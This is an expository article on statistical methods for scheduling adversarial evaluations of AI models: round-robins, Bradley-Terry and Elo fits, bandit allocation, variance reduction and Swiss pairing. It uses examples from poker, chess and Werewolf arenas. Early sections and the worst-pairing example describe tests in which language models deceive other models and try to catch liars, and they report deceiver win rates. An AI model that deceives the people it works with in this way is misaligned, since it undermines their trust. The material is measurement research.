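# Choosing which AI models to test against each other when evaluation games are limited

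## The allocation problem: pairings, games and what is being estimated

An adversarial capability test is a test of an AI model in which the result depends on how another model plays against it. Evaluators use such tests for abilities that need an opponent, such as bluffing, lying, catching a liar, and attacking or defending a computer system. They have to decide which pairings to test and how many games to give each one. A pairing is two models matched against each other, with roles assigned where the roles differ. The number of possible pairings grows with the square of the number of models, and every game takes many calls to expensive models. The budget, which is the total number of games or total cost the evaluator can afford, therefore soon becomes too small to get precise results for every pairing. The allocation problem is how to divide the budget among the pairings.

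### Tests with an opponent

Two-player poker is a symmetric test because both sides play by the same rules. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play it on Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform for matches between models. They dealt each sequence of cards twice with the seats swapped, so that each model also played the hands its opponent had held.

Other tests have two roles. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) built a small version of the party game Mafia in which one player is secretly a criminal and must talk its way out of arrest. A detective knows who the criminal is and has to say so. A villager, who knows nothing, has to decide which of the two to believe. When a single model plays both detective and villager, the game becomes a contest between a deceiver and a detecting side, and the result depends heavily on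 which model takes which side. GPT-4.1 Mini won 7 of 100 games as the deceiver against Grok 3 Mini. When the roles were exchanged, Grok 3 Mini won 47 of 100.

These games are fairly directly relevant to safety. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, argues that Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia, lets researchers test both how well a model deceives and how well it spots manipulation, without the stakes of real deployment. *WOLF* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which models lied convincingly but were poor at noticing lies. Games also reduce the amount of labelling evaluators have to do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) proposes giving a lie-detection tool to one of two equally able players. Without the tool each should win half the time, so any shift away from 50% measures how useful the tool is, and nobody has to mark individual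 statements as lies.

A score means little until one knows who the opponents were. Claude Opus 4.1 won 57 of 100 games as the deceiver when GPT-4.1 Mini made up the other side, but 15 of 100 when Grok 3 Mini did. In poker, GPT-5 mini finished last of the ten models by a wide margin in chips, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Grok 4 finished third and won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, but it came out ahead in only three of its nine pairings. An evaluator who had mostly matched Grok 4 with GPT-5 mini would have greatly overrated Grok 4.

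The natural object to estimate is the win-rate table, which gives, for every pairing, the true probability that the first model beats the second, meaning its share of wins over an endless run of games. In a symmetric game, the entry for B against A is one minus the entry for A against B (counting a draw as half a win), so n models have n(n − 1)/2 pairings to estimate: 45 for 10 models, 190 for 20. When the roles differ, a attackers and d defenders form a × d pairings. Ten models that each take both roles therefore form 100 pairings, or 90 if no model plays itself. A third role multiplies the count again. If different models may play the detective and the villager, ten models can fill the three roles of the small Mafia game in 1,000 ways, of which Costa and Vicente played 140, at 100 games each.

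### How many games one entry takes

The standard error of a win rate is roughly the typical distance between the observed share of wins and the true one. It equals √(p(1 − p)/g), where p is the win rate and g the number of games. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it next to every score. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. After 100 games at a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points and the interval extends about 10 points either way, so the gap between 57 wins and 15 is real. But against Mistral 7B detectors, Grok 3 Mini won 59 of 100 games as the deceiver and Claude Opus 4.1 won 48, a difference that could easily be luck.

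To say which of two models is stronger, the evaluator needs a 95% confidence interval for the win rate that excludes 50%. The standard error is largest at a win rate of 50%, where it equals 0.5/√g for g games. Using this cautious value, the evaluator needs (0.98/(p − 0.5))² games for a win rate of p.

| True win rate | Games for a 95% interval to exclude 50% | Games to succeed in 80% of attempts |
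|---|---|---|
| 55% | 384 | 785 |
| 60% | 96 | 196 |
| 70% | 24 | 49 |

The middle column is optimistic because it assumes that the observed share equals the true one. In about half of all runs the observed share is lower, so an evaluator who plays 384 games at a true rate of 55% fails to reach a verdict about half the time. Miller's sample-size formula lets the evaluator set the chance of success beforehand, and choosing 80% roughly doubles the number of games. Either way, the number of games rises with the inverse square of the lead, so halving the lead quadruples the games needed. If all 45 pairings among ten models were as close as 55 to 45, even 384 games per pairing would mean 17,280 games in total, and twenty models would need 72,960.

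These calculations also assume that games are independent, which they often are not. In the Game Arena poker matches, the models played episodes of 100 hands and could see every earlier hand in the episode. The 20,000 hands of one pairing are therefore 200 episodes rather than 20,000 independent trials, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling whole episodes. The correction can be large. On one reading-comprehension test, where many questions share a passage, Miller found a standard error three times as large as the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

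### One strength per model

Few evaluators treat 190 entries as 190 unrelated unknowns. The usual shortcut is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a single strength π and sets the chance that i beats j at

π_i / (π_i + π_j).

In the Bradley–Terry model, a player of strength 2 beats a player of strength 1 two times in three. Predictions depend only on the ratios between strengths, so the analyst fixes the scale by convention. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) sets the geometric mean at 1, so a player's strength equals the odds of beating the average player. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model replaces n(n − 1)/2 free numbers, one for each pair, with n − 1. For 20 AI models, that means 19 numbers instead of 190.

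An Elo rating is the same strength on the logarithmic scale that chess uses: R = 400 × log₁₀ π, plus any constant. The chance that i beats j becomes

1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

On the Elo scale, a 35-point lead means a win rate of 55%, a 100-point lead means 64%, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The traditional Elo system adjusts ratings after every game, raising the winner's and lowering the loser's by more when the result is more surprising. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) notes that each adjustment is a small step towards strengths that make the results more probable under the Bradley-Terry model. Because the final ratings can depend on the order of the games, *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a platform where researchers vote on models' answers to scientific questions, fits all the comparisons at once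 and reports the fitted strengths as Elo ratings.

Fitting all at once usually means maximum likelihood: choose the strengths under which the observed results were most probable. If i beat j on w_ij occasions, the likelihood is the product, over all i and j, of (π_i/(π_i + π_j)) raised to the power w_ij. Setting its derivatives to zero yields a condition that is easy to put in words: for every model, the fitted strengths must predict exactly the total number of wins that the model had. No general formula gives the answer directly. A computer starts from any positive strengths and repeatedly replaces each π_i with

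(wins of i) / (sum over opponents j of games between i and j, divided by π_i + π_j)

until the numbers settle. Newman's own variant of this procedure reaches the same answer over a hundred times faster in some cases. Neither works if a model has won every game or lost every game, because its strength then runs off to infinity or zero. The same trouble arises whenever the models split into two groups and one group has never taken a game off the other.

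If model A beats model B in 60 of 90 games, and B beats model C in 60 of 90, the odds are 2 to 1 in both pairings, so strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit the results exactly. On the Elo scale, with C set to 0, A is rated 241 and B 120. Although A and C have not played each other, the fitted rating model predicts that A would win 80% of their games, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 88%.

Suppose the evaluator now plays 90 games between A and C, and A wins only 54 of them, or 60%. A, B and C now have 114, 90 and 66 wins in total. The best-fitting strengths move to about 1.44, 1 and 0.69, and the Elo ratings shrink to 128, 64 and 0. Those strengths predict 53 wins for A against B and 61 against C. The predictions add up to A's actual total of 114, as they must, but A actually won 60 against B and 54 against C. If the Bradley-Terry model held for these models, a mismatch this large across the three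 pairings would occur in about one in a hundred such experiments.

In the example, games between A and B and between B and C also give evidence about A against C, so an evaluator who trusts the rating model can play few or no games for some pairings. That evidence depends on the assumption that one number per model is enough. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, no set of strengths can reproduce all three results. Smaller failures of the assumption also matter, and a list of ratings with an error bar on each tends to hide them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly argues that leaderboards in general necessarily lose information when they reduce all the paired comparisons to one rating per model, and that one error bar per model is not always enough to compare any two.

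### What the evaluator wants to know

Which games are worth playing depends on the target quantity, meaning what the evaluator wants to know. It might be the strongest model, the top few, the full ranking, the differences in strength between models, whether a model passes some threshold, or the worst pairing, such as the attacker with the highest success rate against a given defender. These targets call for quite different games, even though they may sound like more or less detailed versions of the same result.

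Suppose four models have the following true win rates. A beats B 55% of the time, and C beats D 52% of the time. A beats C 78% of the time and D 79%, while B beats C 74% and D 76%. The totals below use the same 95% rule as before and assume the evaluator knows in advance which pairings to test.

| Target quantity | Where the games go | Rough total |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest model | Nearly all to A against B | 410 |
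| Top two | A and B against C and D | 55 |
| Full order | Neighbours, mostly C against D | 2,800 |
| Distance between neighbours, to within 50 Elo points | Neighbours, with B against C getting the most | 610 |
| Whether C stays below a 25% win rate against A | Only A against C | 730 |
| The opponent that does best against A | A against each of the others | 90 |

The pairing of C and D needs about 2,400 games if the evaluator wants the full order, but should get none if the goal is to find the strongest model. (The figure for the full order also assumes that a model that beats the one ranked just below it would beat every model further down, as is true under Bradley-Terry.) Measuring the gaps in strength reverses the priorities again. C and D then need only about 190 games, since an estimate of "nearly level" is good enough, while B and C need about 240, because each game between unequal models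 gives less information about the size of the gap. A dozen games between A and C are enough to tell which is better, but it takes hundreds to tell whether the weaker model's win rate is above or below 25% when the true rate is 22%.

The Mafia data include a real example of the worst pairing. With Grok 3 Mini as the detector, DeepSeek V3.1 won 20 of 100 games as the deceiver, Claude Sonnet 4 won 19 and Claude Opus 4.1 won 15. None of the other seven deceivers won more than 8. An evaluator who wanted to find the most dangerous deceiver for that detector would give any further games to the leading three, and none to pairings with other detectors. The quantity a safety test should estimate depends on how the result will be used, so statistics alone cannot determine it.

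### A fixed budget or a fixed confidence

No real evaluator knows the win rates beforehand, and the study of "bandits" offers two ways to set up the problem of learning them. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player samples uncertain options (the "arms") to learn which is best. Under a fixed budget, the number of samples is given and the aim is to minimize the chance of a wrong answer. Under fixed confidence, the acceptable chance of error is given and the aim is to minimize the average number of samples needed to reach it (Goldberger, 2026, *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*). Both settings also apply to finding the best few options and to finding all those above a threshold (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016, *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*).

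In the four-model example, an evaluator with 100 games left for A and B will name the wrong one about 16% of the time, and with 400 games about 2% of the time. A fixed-budget evaluator accepts whatever error rate the budget allows. A fixed-confidence evaluator who insists on an error rate of 5% would need about 270 games even if the size of the gap between A and B were known. Since it is not, the evaluator also needs a rule for deciding when to stop as results come in. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) describes fixed confidence as a stopping-time problem and fixed budget as a resource allocation problem.

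Goldberger measures how much an algorithm with a fixed budget loses by not knowing the win rates, comparing it with an oracle that knows every option's true average and divides its samples in the best fixed proportions, mostly among the leader and its closest challengers. With K options, where K is three or more, there is some problem for every algorithm on which its error shrinks at no more than 1/(1 + ln(K)/8) of the oracle's exponential rate. For ten options that is 78%, so the algorithm needs at least 29% more samples than the oracle to reach the same very small error on that problem. There is no such gap under fixed confidence in the limit of very small error, because a single known algorithm reaches the theoretical minimum number of samples on every problem.

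*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any fixed-confidence algorithm into a fixed-budget one that needs about as many samples, up to logarithmic factors. For an evaluator, the practical difference is mostly whether they can guarantee the number of games or the error rate in advance.

All of these results apply to options that each have their own average. A set of attackers facing one defender fits that description well, but the search for the strongest model does not quite fit, because each game involves two of the options and shows only which one won.

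## Playing every pairing equally often

The simplest way to divide a limited number of games is a round-robin, in which every model plays every other model the same number of times. Every model meets the same opponents, so a low score cannot be explained by a harder set of opponents. The evaluator fixes the schedule before the first game, so the games can run in any order or all at once.

Equal schedules also make the ranking depend less on the rating model. When every pairing has been played equally often, ranking models by fitted Bradley-Terry strength gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, because the fit has to reproduce those totals. An evaluator who distrusts the Bradley-Terry model can therefore rank by wins alone. Each model's share of games won then directly estimates its Borda score, which is its chance of beating another model chosen at random.

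A round-robin also gives an estimate for every entry in the win-rate table, including those nobody would have thought to check. An evaluator who had dropped GPT-5 mini from the Game Arena poker matches after a few heavy defeats might never have learned that it tended to beat Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the top model in both chess and Werewolf.

### Kaggle Game Arena

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a full round-robin in each of three games for Kaggle Game Arena, using five companies' leading models as of February 2026. They report ten models, but the chess ranking lists eleven and the Werewolf ranking lists eight.

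| Game | Models | Amount of play | Basis of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 11 (55 pairings) | 40 games per pairing, 2,200 in all | Elo ratings from a Bradley-Terry fit |
| Poker | 10 (45 pairings) | 20,000 hands per pairing, 900,000 in all | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
| Werewolf | 8 | 31,472 games with eight players each | Skill in each role |

In chess, each model played 20 games as white and 20 as black against every opponent. The models had to work out which moves were legal, and four illegal attempts in one turn lost the game. They all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so the 40 games in each pairing may have provided less evidence than 40 independent games would. The team therefore ran a second version in which each game began from one of 20 popular openings, and the ranking barely changed.

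The poker score measures winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. GPT-5.2 came first with 47 big blinds per 100 hands (95% interval 40 to 54). o3 came second with 30 (22 to 38), and the two intervals do not overlap.

A Werewolf game has eight players rather than two: two werewolves, a seer who learns one player's role each night, a doctor who can protect one player a night, and four ordinary villagers. A model's raw win rate depends partly on which role and teammates it happened to draw, so the team estimated skill separately for each role before combining the results into one "equilibrium rating". This takes many games because each game has only one seer. The eight models averaged 3,934 games each in that role, enough for a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The separate estimates showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning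 were weak as seers, which an overall win rate would have hidden.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used the same 31,472 games to study what happens to a team when one model replaces another, and found that bringing in Gemini 3 Pro Preview helped in every role, whichever model it replaced. They also tried to rank all 28 possible pairs of models as partnerships, but the results were too close for a clear ranking, with three partnerships tied for first on one measure. Researchers can reuse round-robin games to study new questions later, but there may not be enough data to answer them.

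At the launch in August 2025, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced a streamed knockout between eight chess-playing models, but said that the final ranking would come from a separate "all-play-all system". Kelly announced a similar arrangement for poker in February 2026. A knockout among eight is good to watch because it takes only seven matches and ends in a final. But it measures the models poorly, because half of them are eliminated after meeting one opponent and 21 of the 28 pairings are never played. Luck also matters more, since a model with a 70% chance of beating each rival has only a 34% chance of winning the three matches in a row it needs to win the tournament.

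### What a small number of games can separate

With 40 games, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 0.5/√40, or 7.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 15 points either way. If there are no draws, a model has to win 27 of the 40 before the evaluator can call it the stronger of the two. Google originally promised more than a hundred matches per pairing, which would have brought the standard error below 5 points. The first ranking used "40+", according to the organisers' statement in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*.

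Forty games per pairing are enough to rank most of the models in the chess table. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's rating was 288 Elo points above o3's, which corresponds to a win rate of 84%. But Gemini 3 Pro Preview led Gemini 3 Flash Preview by only 28 points, or a win rate of 54%, and confirming a lead that small takes about 600 games between the two. When the games began from set openings, Gemini 3 Flash Preview finished 10 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

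Foaster, a French startup, ran a much smaller round-robin with its own six-player version of Werewolf. Seven models played ten games in each of the 21 possible pairings, 210 in all, with the two sides swapping roles. With ten games, the standard error of a pairing's win rate is 16 percentage points. Only a result of 9–1 or 10–0 is strong evidence that one model is better, and a model with a true win rate of 70% would get such a result about 15% of the time.

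Pooling the pairings helps because it gives each model 60 games. According to the news site The Decoder, GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games, Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.3% and GPT-oss-120B 15%. That leaves an average of 44% for the other four. GPT-5 was clearly the strongest and GPT-oss-120B clearly the weakest.

The order in between is much less certain. For n models of similar strength that play g games per pairing, the standard error of the difference between two fitted Elo ratings is about

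491 / √(n × g).

For Foaster's benchmark, this standard error is 59 points, and somewhat more in practice because the models were not all similar. The models ranked third to sixth had ratings of 1,188, 1,176, 1,173 and 1,130, a range of about one standard error. Foaster also published separate ratings for werewolves and villagers, each based on only 30 games per model.

Small samples can also make models look as if they beat each other in a cycle. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles in their full set of Werewolf games, but random samples of 1,000 of those games contained two cycles on average.

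### The cost of a complete table

Foaster described even its simple version of the game as "already costly in tokens", and adding one model to a round-robin of n models means n new pairings. A twelfth chess model in Game Arena would need 440 games, and an eleventh poker model 200,000 hands. Companies also retire old models, and a newcomer cannot play an opponent that is no longer available, so the table will be missing some pairings whatever the budget.

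Many of the games also go to pairings whose winner is easy to predict. According to the published chess ratings, 33 of the 55 pairings were between models more than 400 Elo points apart, a gap at which the weaker side wins at most one game in eleven. Those pairings took up 1,320 of the 2,200 games. Only four pairings were between models within 100 points of each other.

Games against other opponents can add little to a comparison of two particular models. The top two models, both Gemini, played 40 games against each other, which gives a standard error of about 55 Elo points for the gap between them. Adding their 720 games against the other nine models reduces this to about 44, if the Bradley-Terry model holds. About 25 more games between the two would have reduced it as much. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues call a fixed number of games per pairing simple and reproducible but "not computationally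 efficient", and want a scheduler that concentrates on uncertain matches.

The objection is weaker when the evaluator wants only ratings. The formula above depends on n × g, which is roughly the number of games each model plays, so twenty models with 20 games per pairing get ratings as precise as ten models with 40. The total rises from 1,800 games to 3,800, so doubling the number of models roughly doubles the number of games instead of quadrupling it. However, the standard error of each entry in the win-rate table grows from 7.9 to 11.2 points. If the evaluator wants a fixed precision for every entry, the total number of games still grows quadratically with the number of models.

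### Getting more from each game

Defenders of the round-robin also reply that each game can be made less noisy. The number of games needed is proportional to the variance of a single result, so halving the standard deviation cuts that number to a quarter.

Balancing the sides is the easiest step. If each model plays white equally often, the advantage of moving first cancels out. Werewolf also needed rule changes, because the villagers won 73% of 500 games under the standard rules when Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight seats. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues barred the doctor from protecting itself or the same player twice in a row, let tied votes pass without an elimination, and rotated who spoke and voted first. The villagers' share of wins fell to 57%, so the result depended less on which side a model was on.

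Mirrored deals, in which Game Arena repeats each deal with the seats swapped, do the same for poker. If good cards are worth an extra 10 chips to model A the first time, they should be worth about as much to model B the second time, so most of the luck cancels out when the two results are added. Some luck remains because the models may bet differently on the second run, and from then on they are no longer playing the same hand.

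Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *AIVAT*, showed how to subtract luck by calculation. Their method starts with a rough estimate, u, of how many chips a player can expect to win from any given situation. After each card, it adjusts the player's result by adding

(average of u over all the cards that could have come) − (u after the card that did come).

This term is negative when the card is lucky and positive when it is unlucky. Because the card probabilities are public, the term averages exactly zero over many hands, however bad the estimate u is. A poor estimate removes less noise, but it cannot favour either player.

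AIVAT also applies the correction to a player's own decisions, provided the evaluator knows how likely the player was to take each action. A player who bluffs one time in five, for example, adds luck to the result by choosing partly at random. Finally, the method replaces the one hand this player held with an average over all the hands it might have held while acting the same way.

In matches between poker programs, correcting for the cards alone cut the standard deviation by 18%, while the full method cut it by 68%. Burch and colleagues then applied AIVAT to 44,852 hands that 33 professional players played against DeepStack, a stronger program with better estimates of u. The standard deviation fell by 85%, which is equivalent to playing 44 times as many hands.

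### One opponent for everyone

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) combines AIVAT with a much cheaper schedule. Instead of playing each other, language models each play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program whose strategy is close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning one that no opponent can beat on average. AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so the benchmark needs about a tenth as many hands. Testing 14 language models cost $5,208 in total, from $3 for GPT-5.4 Nano to $1,915 for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. At that setting's cost per hand, the 180,000 hands that each model played in Game Arena would cost about $69,000 for one model.

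The tenfold saving does not apply to a round-robin of commercial language models. To achieve it, AIVAT needs to know the probabilities with which at least one player chooses its actions. A poker program can supply them, but a language model normally returns only the action it chose. When both strategies are unknown, AIVAT can correct only for the cards, which cuts the standard deviation by 18% and the number of hands needed by about a third.

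Without AIVAT, comparing similar models through a fixed reference opponent takes more games than a round-robin. Suppose ten such models play 40 games per pairing, or 360 games each. To measure the differences between their ratings equally precisely against a reference of similar strength, each model would have to play 400 games. The round-robin takes 1,800 games in total instead of 4,000, because every game tests two of the models. If the reference program costs almost nothing to run, this advantage roughly disappears, since the evaluator pays for only one model per game. The remaining benefit of a fixed reference is that a new model adds one pairing to the schedule instead of one for each existing model.

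Testing every model against a single reference opponent gives the evaluator only one column of the win-rate table, and the evaluator has to infer the rest. The way the reference plays also affects which weaknesses that column can reveal. Provost and colleagues point out that GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark detects only actions that lose chips against perfect play, and not sensible actions chosen with the wrong frequency. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who picks at random, but loses every game to one who notices the habit.

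The choice of opponents matters because a model that is good at exploiting weak players can look bad against one that has no weaknesses to exploit. Grok 4 may be an example. In Game Arena it won 27 big blinds per 100 hands, largely by taking chips from weak players, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost 15. Against GTO Wizard AI, Grok 4 lost 60, about as much as a player who always folds, while Gemini 3 Pro lost only 30. The settings differed, including the size of the chip stacks, and the margins of error on the GTO Wizard AI results are wide.

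The best evidence on how much the choice of reference matters comes from a neighbouring field, in which one language model judges the written answers of others. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models in all 231 pairings on 750 prompts, then ranked them using each model in turn as the sole reference. The best reference ordered 5 of the 231 pairs differently from the full comparison, and the worst ordered 21 differently. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. References from the middle of the field generally worked best.

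*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found similar instability among 20 models. When each model took a turn as the reference, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. A round-robin with Bradley-Terry ratings agreed slightly better with human preferences than the standard fixed reference did, with a rank correlation of 96.4% rather than 95.0%. The study compared finished answers. In a game, the opponent also influences what a model does, so the choice of reference could well matter more.

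Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against a fixed reference unless the question already involves one. If an evaluator wants to know which attackers can get past one defender, that defender is the natural opponent for all of them. For a general ranking, they recommend a middling model, which a trial on as few as ten prompts can help identify. But a model stays middling only until stronger ones arrive. The evaluator then has to either keep a reference that distinguishes the new models poorly or switch to a new one and have all the old models play it.

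## Matching models of similar strength: Swiss pairing and its relatives

A round-robin gives a mismatch as many games as a close contest. Matching models of roughly equal strength skips most of the mismatches. Chess organisers do this when a field is too large for everyone to play everyone. Their method, Swiss pairing, is named after an 1895 tournament in Zurich. In each round, it matches players with similar records so far.

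### What one game is worth

The statistical case rests on a short formula. Write the gap between models A and B as d = ln(π_A/π_B), the logarithm of the odds that A wins. If A's chance of winning is p, then under the Bradley-Terry model one game carries

p(1 − p)

units of information about d. The unit is Fisher information, which Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, explains as how much a single observation reveals about an unknown quantity. (Formally, it is the average of minus the second derivative of the log-probability of the result. Here that derivative is −p(1 − p) whether A wins or loses.) Information adds up over games, and no unbiased estimate can have a variance below 1 divided by the total. After g games, the standard error of the gap is therefore about 1/√(g × p(1 − p)), or 174 times that in Elo points.

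| Stronger model's win rate | Information per game | Games for a standard error of 50 Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 48 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 64 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 134 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1,219 |

Win rates of 98% and 99% are about 120 Elo points apart, but they differ by only one game in a hundred, so an evaluator needs many games to distinguish them. Between evenly matched models, an extra 120 points for one raises its win rate from 50% to 67%, which takes far fewer games to detect.

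The formula measures information about the gap in strength, so it supports close matches for estimating ratings and rankings. The case for them is much weaker when an evaluator wants to fill in the win-rate table, because the same number of games gives a more precise win rate when the match is lopsided. After 100 games, the standard error is 5 percentage points at a win rate of 50% and 1 point at 99%.

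### A Swiss tournament of eight models

In this example, eight models, A to H, play matches of 40 games with the sides balanced. The model that wins more games gets one point, and a tied match gives each model half a point.

| Round | Results | Points afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A beats E, B beats F, D beats H, C and G tie | A, B, D: 1; C, G: ½; E, F, H: 0 |
| 2 | A beats B, C beats D, G beats E, F beats H | A: 2; C, G: 1½; B, D, F: 1; E, H: 0 |
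| 3 | A beats C, B beats G, D beats F, E beats H | A: 3; B, D: 2; C, G: 1½; E, F: 1; H: 0 |

The organiser pairs the models at random for the first round, then sorts them by points for the second and pairs them from the top. A plays B, which leaves D as the only other model on one point. C and G each have half a point, but they have already met, and Swiss rules forbid repeats. So D drops down to play C, G drops down to play E, and F plays H. In the third round, A plays C, one of the two models just behind it, and the other matches again follow the standings as closely as the rule against repeats allows. With an odd number of models, one would sit out each round, usually for a free point.

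Each round roughly halves the number of unbeaten models, so eight models need three rounds to leave one unbeaten. Those rounds take 12 matches, compared with 28 in a round-robin. In general, a Swiss tournament of n models takes about (n/2) × log₂ n matches. Twenty models need five rounds and 50 matches instead of 190, and a hundred models need seven rounds and 350 matches instead of 4,950.

Playing fewer matches can make the results less precise. At 40 games a match, each of the eight models plays 120 games instead of the 280 it would play in a round-robin. If the eight are about equally good, the skipped games would have been as informative as the ones played, so the error bars are wider. Swiss pairing saves games without losing precision only to the extent that the games it skips are lopsided. It also takes longer, because no round can start until the previous one has finished.

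The final points give only a crude ranking. B and D both have two points, and chess organisers would usually break the tie by adding up their opponents' points, which puts B ahead by 5½ to 2½. But C finishes half a point behind D, even though C beat D and lost only to A, while D got its points against F and H. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using the points only to choose opponents, then fitting Bradley-Terry strengths to all the games.

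When a test has two roles, such as attacker and defender, models can be ranked in one list or in a separate list for each role. A single list works if both models play both roles in every match, but a strong attacker that defends badly will sit in the middle of it and meet poorly matched opponents in both roles. Separate lists avoid this because each attacker meets a defender that has done about equally well.

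### How close Swiss rankings come to a full round-robin

Most published tests of Swiss pairing for language models use a judge model to compare two finished answers. Because the answers already exist, skipping a pairing saves only a call to the judge. In an adversarial capability test, skipping a pairing saves a whole game, so Swiss pairing is more attractive there, although most of the evidence comes from the easier setting of comparing finished answers.

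In the most detailed comparison, *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had nine models write jokes for 300 news headlines and used Llama 3.3 70B to judge which of two jokes was funnier. A round-robin took 36 comparisons per headline, or 10,800 in all. Their scheduler sorts the models by a provisional score and works down the list, pairing each model that still lacks an opponent with the closest rival in score, with a preference for rivals it has met least. The evaluator sets the total number of comparisons, and at the maximum the schedule becomes a round-robin. The final ratings come from a Bradley-Terry fit that doesn't use the provisional scores.

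With three rounds per headline, a third of the games in a full round-robin, the ranking put 3 of the 36 pairs of models in a different order from the round-robin. With two rounds, or 22% of the games, 5 pairs differed. A second set of 400 prompts gave the same counts. GPT-5 always came first and the same two models always came last, so nearly all the differences were in the middle of the ranking, where the models were closest in strength.

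Ajayi and Mitra report a Kendall correlation of 0.889 between the three-round ranking and the round-robin on the headlines. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, but with 3 of 36 pairs reversed, that comes to 0.833. Their average of 0.861 for three rounds instead measures how well rankings agree across two judges and two sets of prompts.

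In the round-robin, the 95% intervals for the ratings were 32 Elo points wide on average. Three rounds widened them to 58 points, a factor of 1.8. Having a third of the data would by itself widen them by a factor of 1.7, so matching models of similar strength did not make the ratings more precise for a given number of comparisons. Two rounds widened the intervals to 114 points, a factor of 3.5, though the loss of data would explain a factor of only 2.1. The two-round intervals were still too narrow, since the round-robin ratings of six of the nine models fell outside them. A likely reason is that the Bradley-Terry model does not quite fit, so a model's rating depends partly on which opponents it faced.

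That matters more here than in a round-robin, where ranking by fitted strength gives the same order as ranking by total wins. Under the two-round schedule, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second after winning 45% of its comparisons, while Kimi K2 ranked fourth after winning 69%. They faced different opponents, and only the rating model can be used to estimate how much to correct for that, so an evaluator who distrusts it has no other basis for ranking them.

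Ajayi and Mitra also ran their scheduler on simulated players that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With nine players and three rounds, the ranking had one pair out of order. With 1,000 players, the scheduler used 0.3% of the possible pairings per prompt and reached a Kendall correlation of 0.90. So Swiss pairing scales well when a single number is enough to describe each player's strength.

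Other tests support the same conclusion but are less demanding. In *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) ranked 12 models as counsellors to 100 simulated clients. Their Swiss tournament had four rounds of six matches, covering 24 of the 66 possible pairings. In each match, a judge compared the two models' transcripts for each client on 12 skills. Chen and colleagues checked this design against a round-robin with only six of the models. The Swiss schedule used 600 comparisons per model instead of 1,000, and the final ratings did not differ significantly. But each model still met about three of its five possible opponents, so the test gives little evidence about tournaments that skip most pairings.

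The published ratings from the 12-model tournament also look too close together. GPT-5.2 came first with 143 and EmoLLM last with 44, which implies that EmoLLM should beat GPT-5.2 36% of the time. But EmoLLM won less than 5% of its comparisons, even though most were against opponents well below GPT-5.2. These figures suggest that the fit stopped before it converged, which would make the ratings from two different schedules more likely to look alike.

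### Inserting one model at a time

Evaluators often want to add a new model to an existing ranking. Xu and colleagues adapted Swiss pairing to this task and called the procedure Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM). The new model first plays a random model from the ranking. SWIM then refits the Bradley-Terry strengths, pairs the new model with the closest model in strength that it has not yet played, and repeats. The number of opponents is about log₂ of the number of models already ranked, as in a binary search, where each comparison halves the range of possible positions.

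To rank 20 models from scratch, SWIM plays 65 pairings instead of the 190 in a full round-robin. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods by drawing 2,000 random groups of models at each group size and measuring how well each method's ranking agreed with human votes. They describe the levels of agreement as nearly identical. This is a weaker result than finding that the two methods' rankings matched, because different rankings can agree equally well with human votes.

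*Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) tested a stricter binary search, which compares a new model with the model in the middle of the ranking, then with the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. This was less accurate than comparing the new model only with the top model on the same number of prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, binary search placed the new model an average of 1.72 places from its correct rank, compared with 1.39 for the simpler method. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the errors were 1.50 and 1.37. The likely reason is that each step is final, so one unlucky result against the middle model leaves the new model in the wrong half. SWIM keeps all the earlier results in its fit, so a result against a later opponent can correct an early mistake.

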